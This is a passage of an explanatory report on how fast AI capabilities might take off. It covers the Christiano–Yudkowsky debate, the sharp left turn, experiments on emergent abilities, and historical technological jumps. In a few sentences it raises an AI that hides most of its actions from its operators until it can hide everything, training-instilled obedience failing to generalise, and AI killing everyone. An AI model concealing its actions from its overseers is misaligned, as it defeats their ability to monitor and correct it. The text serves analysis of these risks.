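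The second premise depends partly on the profit motive. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would have paid for an AI that could transform the economy, and its owner would have made enormous profits for six months. Christiano thinks someone would almost certainly have taken that opportunity.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies similar reasoning to thresholds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres per second. A manufacturer whose guns reach only 100 metres per second would spend heavily to pass that threshold, even if the better gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might then jump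 without a jump in the value buyers get for their money.

Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI will have precursors, but not that their effects will be proportional to how close they come to it. No earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency with 95% of the ideas behind Bitcoin was handling 10% as many transactions one year before it. Technology produces cognitive ability, which produces effects in the world, and either step can be abrupt. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason not to act until it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability can change its behaviour completely. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone.

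Christiano's argument depends on people knowing where the important thresholds are. In the gun example, manufacturers invest in the faster gun in advance because they know that 500 metres per second matters. If nobody knows where a threshold is, nobody spends the right amount to reach it, and whoever crosses it may gain far more than they spent.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example of such a threshold is human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet only humans have been to the moon. So a fairly small change to a brain can greatly increase what its owner can do, and the same might be true of an AI.

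The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares the roughly seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern humans with 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but it shows why Yudkowsky does not expect a long period in which AI is nearly as useful as people.

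Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and skill at science or at passing on knowledge made little difference to that. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers do select for useful abilities, so they should find simple improvements early, while their systems are still weak.

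Yudkowsky accepted that AI might become general at an earlier and weaker stage than animals did, but he argued that human evolution is still evidence about which minds are possible. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to open up many new kinds of work at once. Developers trying to make AI useful could come across a similar addition.

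Part of the jump may come from how culture works, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about nine copies on average before someone loses it, compared with about nineteen at 95%. A small improvement in learning therefore roughly doubles how long knowledge lasts, and so how much of it can build up. But this supports AI Impacts' objection that humans may owe their success less to cleverer individuals than to groups that share what they learn. AI models already train on the written knowledge of those groups, so they may have received much of this gain at the start.

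Growth in size alone is weak evidence that AI is about to jump in capability. As Alexander notes, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, without any comparable gain in power. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is about 1.8 trillion. None of those roughly five quadruplings changed the world as much as the arrival of humans did. Human evolution shows that a jump is possible, but not how close today's AI is to one. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes this too, on the grounds that nobody knows which change in the human brain was decisive.

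### The missing ingredient

A jump could also happen if general intelligence needs several components and is of little use until all of them work. Researchers may then spend many years building most of the components with little to show for it, and adding the last one would make the whole system useful at once.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system's usefulness is the product of its scores on five abilities, each from 0 to 1. With four abilities at 0.9 and the fifth at 0.05, the product is about 0.03. Raising only the fifth to 0.9 increases the product to 0.59, 18 times as much.

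*If Anyone Builds It* suggests long-term memory and continual learning as possible missing components. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AI lacks something more fundamental, a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He takes the human brain as proof that it exists. He expects its discovery to produce a far more powerful kind of AI that also needs much less compute, in a world unprepared for it.

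Christiano objects that such discoveries are rare in a crowded field. When many groups are looking for improvements, one usually finds a poor version of an idea first, and others gradually make it better. In the calculation above, the fifth ability would then rise from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 before it reached 0.9, and the system would become useful little by little. A single project can still improve suddenly when it adopts a method that others already use, but this does not improve the best system in the world. Later in the exchange, Christiano said that large improvements in big industries take a lot of work, which he called a strong regularity. Developers could also combine an early version of a new kind of AI with existing language models, so it would not have to start from nothing.

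The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a clear break in the trend, and one that needed only a small amount of new technology. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters an area where the best programs had come from individual programmers, and that even this one was worth only a few years of progress. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it became extremely powerful, which would leave few neglected areas. He would move toward Yudkowsky's view if annual spending on AI research and development jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

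Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract a lot of money while little of it goes to the part that matters. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, the world was spending a great deal on transport but very little on machines like theirs. Similarly, somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even while the industry spent trillions on other approaches.

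So the disagreement is partly about how to define the field. In 1903, the field of flight was fairly crowded if it includes balloons and airships, but few people were working on powered aeroplanes. Christiano's reasoning is strong for improvements to language models, which many well-funded companies are trying to make, but much weaker for an approach those companies ignore, which is the case Byrnes has in mind. But AI Impacts points out that few of the many simple things people have invented caused a large discontinuity, so people who believe intelligence has a simple core also need a reason to think it is unusual.

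### The narrow human range

A weak student and a brilliant scientist might be almost in the same place on a scale that runs from insects to the most intelligent machines anyone could build, even though the difference between them seems large to people. If so, an AI that moves up the scale at a steady speed would spend a long time below all humans, pass through the human range quickly and soon be far above it.

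Human brains give some support for a jump without a feedback loop. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the brains of less and more intelligent people differ by less than a factor of ten in computing power, judging by size and number of neurons. GPT-4, which OpenAI released just under three years after GPT-3, used about 100 times as much computing power. At that pace, AI would cross a tenfold range in less than a year and a half.

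However, AI does not improve along a single scale. GPT-4 could write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which many people can't, but failed at things almost anyone can do. Davidson therefore gave a much wider range for the gap between AI that could do 20% of human jobs and AI that could do all of them. He put it at one to nine factors of ten, with about four most likely. Four would take five or six years at the pace of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His model gives three years instead because growing investment and help from AI speed up progress. AI Impacts likewise notes that there is no single moment when AI starts to compete with humans, because people vary in skill and the gap between people and machines varies by task.

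Uneven abilities can also support the case for a jump. To replace a person, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by the time it is good enough at the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the rest. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. If AI in general develops this way, the first system that can do everything a person can would already be superhuman at most of it.

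Some of a machine's strengths add little until it can replace a person, so the gain from them can come suddenly. People can often use its other strengths earlier, which spreads out the gain. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in finding the way. But a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a driver who still has to turn the wheel. For AI, the most important strength of this kind may be speed of thought, because a person who has to read and approve each step can't work at the machine's pace.

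Christiano expected AI to pass through the human range slowly on many tasks. He also argued that AI should be improving at about the same pace when it overtakes humans as it was just before. If AI takes about a year to double its effect on research, it should overtake human researchers while it is still doubling about once a year. It would make little sense for people to stay ahead until AI was doubling every ten seconds. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to measure this kind of progress, and asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution.

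### The last tasks to be automated

Suppose a research project consists of many tasks that people do one after another, and that AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. If the automated tasks now take no time at all, only the remaining fraction 1−*f* still does, so the project goes faster by a factor of

1/(1−*f*)

Automating the first half of a project's work doubles its speed, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation, which raises it from 50 to 100 times the original speed. If AI took over another ten percentage points of the work every year, the project would run twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine, and it would take no time after ten.

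Automated work does take some time, however. If AI does its tasks *s* times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1−*f* + *f*/*s*):

| Share automated | AI takes no time | AI is 1,000 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 1,000 | 10 |

Automating the last 1% of a project speeds it up by less than a tenth if AI is only ten times as fast as people, but makes it eleven times faster if AI is a thousand times as fast. A late jump therefore needs AI that is very fast at all the work, including any experiments, and a two-month training run doesn't get shorter when no people are involved.

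Whether there is a jump also depends on how the human share shrinks. If it halves every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the speed doubles every year as long as AI's own working time is negligible, and there is no jump. The late explosion happens if the human share falls by the same amount each year until it reaches zero.

Christiano thought it would shrink smoothly. He argued that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will have been improving its results only a little. A company that waits weeks for a human check that catches few errors will skip the check for most of its work long before AI can do the check equally well, because it gives up a little quality and gets much of the extra speed early. Yudkowsky did not think this matched history and mentioned horses and cars, but he had little interest in the argument about full automation because his own view does not depend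 on it.

But some human steps remain for reasons other than the quality of AI's work. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said that he was counting the output of the whole system, including its real bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if a human gatekeeper kept that output from ever doubling. He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The human share of the work would then fall suddenly because of a decision, even if the technology had improved smoothly for years.

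### Unused hardware, data and methods

An "overhang" is a stock of a resource that AI could use but does not yet. If the stock grows until some change makes it usable, the effect can be much larger than the change.

Hardware is the usual example. Finding a good design for an AI probably takes more computing than training it, and training takes much more than running one copy. A lab that has just trained a powerful AI therefore has enough hardware to run many copies. Suppose it trained the model on 10,000 chips and each copy needs one chip to work at the speed of a person. The lab could run 10,000 copies on the day training ends, and in 100 days they would do more than 2,700 person-years of work.

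AI Impacts objects that nearly all software is easy to copy. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of computers can run it the same day, but most of them already run a player only slightly worse. A new AI model would likewise run on chips that had been running an earlier model almost as good. Copying can make a jump larger, but it does not create one. AI Impacts argues similarly about size that if adding hardware is a cheap way to get much better AI, developers will already be using enormous amounts of hardware before their AI reaches human level.

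These objections assume that each model improves only a little on the last. An overhang is most dangerous when a new method can suddenly make far better use of the same chips. Yudkowsky imagined a group that adds the last component of a working artificial mind, then finds it can build one a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast.

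Data can build up in the same way. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes points out that hundreds of thousands of published papers contain results that nobody has analysed well, and that he often finds what he needs for his neuroscience work in them. An AI with better scientific judgement could make many discoveries from these papers without waiting for new experiments. How suddenly it would make them depends on how suddenly that judgement improves, because if it improves gradually, slightly worse AIs will already have made the easier discoveries.

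### The sharp left turn

In the 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted that AI would at some point take a "sharp left turn". He argued that many different tasks reward the same few skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and making good plans, and that these skills also work far outside the tasks on which an AI learned them. A system that becomes good enough at them should therefore improve in many fields at once, including ones it wasn't trained in. Humans, for example, reached the moon without first being bred for generations to be better rocket engineers.

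Soares says this jump is different from recursive self-improvement, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He separately claims that the AI's abilities would carry over to new situations, but the training that made it obey its developers would not. That claim could be wrong even if the jump happened, and the same safety problem could arise if abilities spread gradually.

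*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the best-known reply. Pope argues that humans took off because they could pass on so much of what they learned. Other animals lose most of what they learn when they die, so each generation starts almost from the beginning. Once humans had overcome this, knowledge could accumulate far faster than evolution changes genes. Language models already take in vast amounts of human knowledge during training, so gaining access to it should not cause a second jump.

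Byrnes thinks this leaves out two of the three things that progress needs. People produce and share new ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero could also improve by itself, but only because the rules of chess determine who wins. In mathematics, software can check whether a proof is correct. No such check exists for military strategy, law or running a business, where people have to rely on their own sense of which ideas are coherent, and that sense can improve with practice. An AI that could do the same in any field might go far beyond existing human knowledge.

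When Byrnes wrote this in January 2025, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, but he did not rule out that models would soon have all three abilities. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so it can produce and select good ideas in at least one field, though mathematics is the field where checking is easiest. Byrnes also had doubts about memory, because the models of early 2025 could correct a mistake within one conversation but could not permanently change what they knew until their developers retrained them.

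If permanent learning is what is missing, the sharp left turn is a version of the missing-ingredient argument, so Christiano's objection applies to it too. Developers could start with models that learn a little and forget a lot, then improve them gradually. Soares gives a good reason to expect general skills to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect them to appear suddenly.

### What each argument predicts

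Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual before. Christiano himself expected Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant of 2021, to earn somewhat less than $10 million a year and then to double that every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. But he accepted that a year of 10% growth in the world economy, clearly caused by AI, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. The two later found a question they could bet on.

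Soares said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. He said seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not say in advance which levels. He admitted that people who doubt his view would probably keep doubting it until it was too late.

The arguments still predict different things before the end:

| Argument | What would support it | What would count against it |
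|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | A small change in size or design brings a large gain across many kinds of work, after similar changes brought little | Changes of similar size keep bringing similar gains |
| Missing ingredient | One group adds a component and its system goes from nearly useless to very useful, with no weaker version on sale before | Several groups release crude versions first, and each is a little more useful than the last |
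| Narrow human range | AI takes years to reach the level of a weak human at a task, then only months to pass the best | AI spends years between the two levels |
| Last tasks automated | Research speeds up modestly while people still do a few steps, then leaps when they stop | Research speeds up steadily as people do less, with no leap at the end |
| Overhang | Output leaps when a new method arrives, with little new hardware or data | Gains keep pace with spending on hardware and data |
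| Sharp left turn | One system improves in many fields at once, including fields without training tasks or automatic checks | Gains stay close to the fields in which developers train and test it |

A fair test of these arguments has to compare successive versions of a model during development. A sudden improvement on release day is not enough to support any of the arguments, because Christiano also expected customers to see steps, and the size of those steps depends on when companies choose to release a model.

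## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers can look for jumps in capability by training models of different sizes in much the same way and giving them all the same tests. For language models, two kinds of measurement seem to give conflicting results.

Pretraining loss falls smoothly. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the loss on it is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. As training compute *C* grows, it follows a curve called a scaling law:

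L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Scores on particular tasks can stay at chance across several model sizes and then rise far above it at the next size up.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

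Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected examples from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems and then a new one, without further training.

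On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. For LaMDA, the improvement came at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

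Scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading, as they were on a test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed the test, and its developers suggested that its design or training might be to blame. PaLM, which had the same basic design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters.

But some of the jumps may look sudden only because the models were so far apart in size. In the MMLU comparison, the second-largest Gopher model had 7 billion parameters, while the largest had 280 billion and took nearly 40 times as much compute to train. With no models in between, a steady improvement would look like a jump.

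The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suspected that better training data and differences in design explained the result. An ability can therefore appear because developers improve their methods, without any increase in size.

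They also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among models whose scores were still at chance, so the small models were improving in a way the scores did not measure.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and it earns a point only if all are right. Its expected score is then about *p*^*L*, which stays near zero for a long time as *p* rises and then climbs steeply.

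"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped under an all-or-nothing score, which counts only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. On a much larger set of problems, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. A test with 100 questions can't reliably distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand times from one that is never right.

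The same pattern held on BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

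Schaeffer and colleagues then created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but the improvement appeared abrupt when the experimenters gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

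These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but not that every reported jump arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues said that large language models might still have emergent abilities.

### A task with ten steps

The same arithmetic applies to work that takes several steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of finishing is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

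| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When accuracy on single steps rises from 80% to 99%, someone measuring those steps sees a modest improvement in a skill the model already had, but anyone using the model for a ten-step task sees it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. For a 100-step task, most of the change comes later, as single-step accuracy rises from 95% to 99.9%.

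The underlying skill grew smoothly, so a developer who measured it could have seen the change coming. But the jump in usefulness is still real, because people pay for finished work, and a program that is 95% correct may not run at all. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described such a jump after trying two new models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. He thought they were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line", so that many much harder coding problems suddenly came within reach.

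Mistakes in real tasks usually do less damage than in the table. A model that checks its work can repair a mistake, and a person can intervene when a step fails. Both make the number of completed tasks rise earlier and more gradually.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain when researchers use a better score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same pretraining loss did equally well on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of model size. Scores improved from the start on eight sets, but on the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

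For the two of these four that consisted of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous score. It stayed flat up to the same threshold. (The Brier score did improve earlier, but they argue that this does not always mean a model has become better at the task.)

Once the scores rose above chance, however, they climbed gradually as the loss kept falling. Nobody could have predicted from the weaker models at what loss the climb would begin, but anyone who tested the models regularly would have had time to react after it began.

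Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, they fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few models in between. The two groups were still visible under a continuous score.

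As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A lab that trains only one model of each size cannot see this. If the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes, the lab may well get two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill requires the third size. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

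Sudden changes also happen while a single model is training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied saved versions of Pythia, a public series of small language models, with ten random seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, and some smaller ones never learned it.

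The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. The repetition task needs two attention patterns at once, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of what the later one could. This is a very small example of the missing-ingredient argument that a model can have almost everything it needs and still fail.

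Even when single skills arrive abruptly, pretraining loss is smooth, probably because it averages over a huge number of skills that models learn at different times. One of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks fits this explanation. It had only 16 rules to learn, and the overall loss fell in visible steps as the model learned one rule after another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, similarly concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported cases of emergence, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous scores and inside models during training.

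### What developers can predict before training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The loss was measured on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. Most predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

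This was a success, but the method works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no trend to extend. It therefore leaves out the problems on which an ability might appear suddenly. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

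*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) identifies another difficulty with multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. If a larger model gives the same two answers 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong where the small model got it right, although the probability of the correct answer has doubled. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as that of the correct one.

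On a set of science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when the researchers counted only the probability relative to the other options, and it was lower still for right-or-wrong scores. Using the Brier score did not restore predictability. So the smoother scores that Schaeffer had recommended a year earlier can make a jump disappear without making the result easy to forecast.

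In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) had scores that followed a smooth, predictable trend as loss fell. The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly for one group's models but followed a smooth curve for another's.

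Abilities jump in only some of the other 61% of cases. Sudden breakthroughs are one of five kinds of irregularity in that group. On other tasks the scores were too noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, or got worse as the models improved. Lourie, Hu and Cho also caution that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

Later work has been more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple curve to their accuracy *Q* on 12 popular benchmarks, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

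−log Q = A/C^α

*A* and *α* (alpha) are constants for each benchmark. The curve's predictions of accuracy were off by about two percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

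But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their result shows that progress on a task can be quite predictable once it has begun, but does not establish when that progress will begin.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives smaller models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and uses the results to predict when it would appear without that training. The method could make this prediction from models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute at which the ability emerges. At the rate compute grew from GPT-3 to GPT-4, that would give about ten months of warning.

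As of late 2026, developers can forecast loss well, average scores over many tasks fairly well, and single tasks unevenly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) again found that accuracy on single tasks varies a lot from one saved version of a model to the next, while measures based on probabilities give smoother trends. Even loss forecasts take a lot of care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that they could get an accurate scaling law from small models only after searching through hundreds of training settings. With 16 settings for each size, they could not reliably find the law.

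Loss is a good guide to ability under controlled conditions. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different methods of stretching a limited supply of data, all fell on one curve linking loss to average test scores. Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that this holds as long as the training data stay the same, and that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. A lab could therefore predict its next model's loss almost exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Labs also change their data between models and add post-training, and these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of either.

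### From model size to takeoff speed

All these experiments compare models by size, compute or loss, or follow one model through training, whereas foom is a claim about calendar time. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute doubled about every five months, so an ability that goes from absent to reliable within one doubling would take about that long to arrive. People could therefore have months to respond to a jump that looks vertical on a chart of model sizes, provided that somebody is testing the intermediate models.

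The jumps are also narrow. A model that suddenly learns to add has not become better at everything, and if very many abilities arrived together, the smooth fall in pretraining loss would probably show a break. Du and colleagues found the same threshold for four sets of questions, but these were exams and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese, so they test something closer to two abilities than four.

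None of the models in these experiments helped to design or train its successor, so the results can't show whether the returns parameter is above 1 or how short the generation time could become. But they suggest how smooth progress could start a feedback loop abruptly. If a research project has 100 steps that must all go right, an AI whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% goes from almost never finishing such a project to finishing more than a third of them.

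This weakens Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful as the one that follows it. On long tasks with no chance to correct mistakes, the slightly worse AI might be nearly useless. His argument is much stronger if people can easily fix the errors, because a lab could then get much of the better model's benefit from the 95% model.

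## Jumps in earlier technologies and in the world economy

Most technologies have a longer history than AI, so they offer some evidence about how often progress jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for such jumps.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures for it. They fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier figures and calculated how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new level. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention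 counts as a 95-year jump.

A noisy or sparse trend can produce large jumps by accident. AI Impacts therefore called a jump "robust" only if the new figure was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, which is a matter of judgement. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had one of at least a century, and 12 (32%) had a robust one of at least a century. Ten events caused all the jumps in this last group:

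| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
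| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
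| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

### A real jump and a famous invention that was not one

Nuclear weapons put explosives thousands of years ahead of their earlier trend. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings, and then reached about 4,500 in 1945. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years. The jump was this large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so no series of slightly better chemical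 explosives could have led up to the bomb.

Nuclear weapons did not clearly bring a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive itself.

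AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people work hard to find small improvements in them. This is close to Christiano's view. But the bomb is also an example of a threshold nobody knew about in advance. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly did not consider such weapons plausible until about 1939. Within a few years, the United States had spent the equivalent of roughly 1% of its 1943 output building them.

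Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump in the trends that AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) measured. US deaths from syphilis fell rapidly around the 1940s, but the largest departure from the trend was equal to only five years of progress. That departure came around 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and the largest drop in any one year was equal to four years of earlier progress.

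Penicillin replaced a syphilis treatment that already worked. Arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who completed the course, which is at least as good as the early results with penicillin. But the course took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. That was a huge improvement, but so was Salvarsan, the arsenic drug that began to replace mercury in 1910. Penicillin may well have felt like a sudden revolution to patients, although treatment was already improving rapidly when it arrived.

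### What these cases can say about AI

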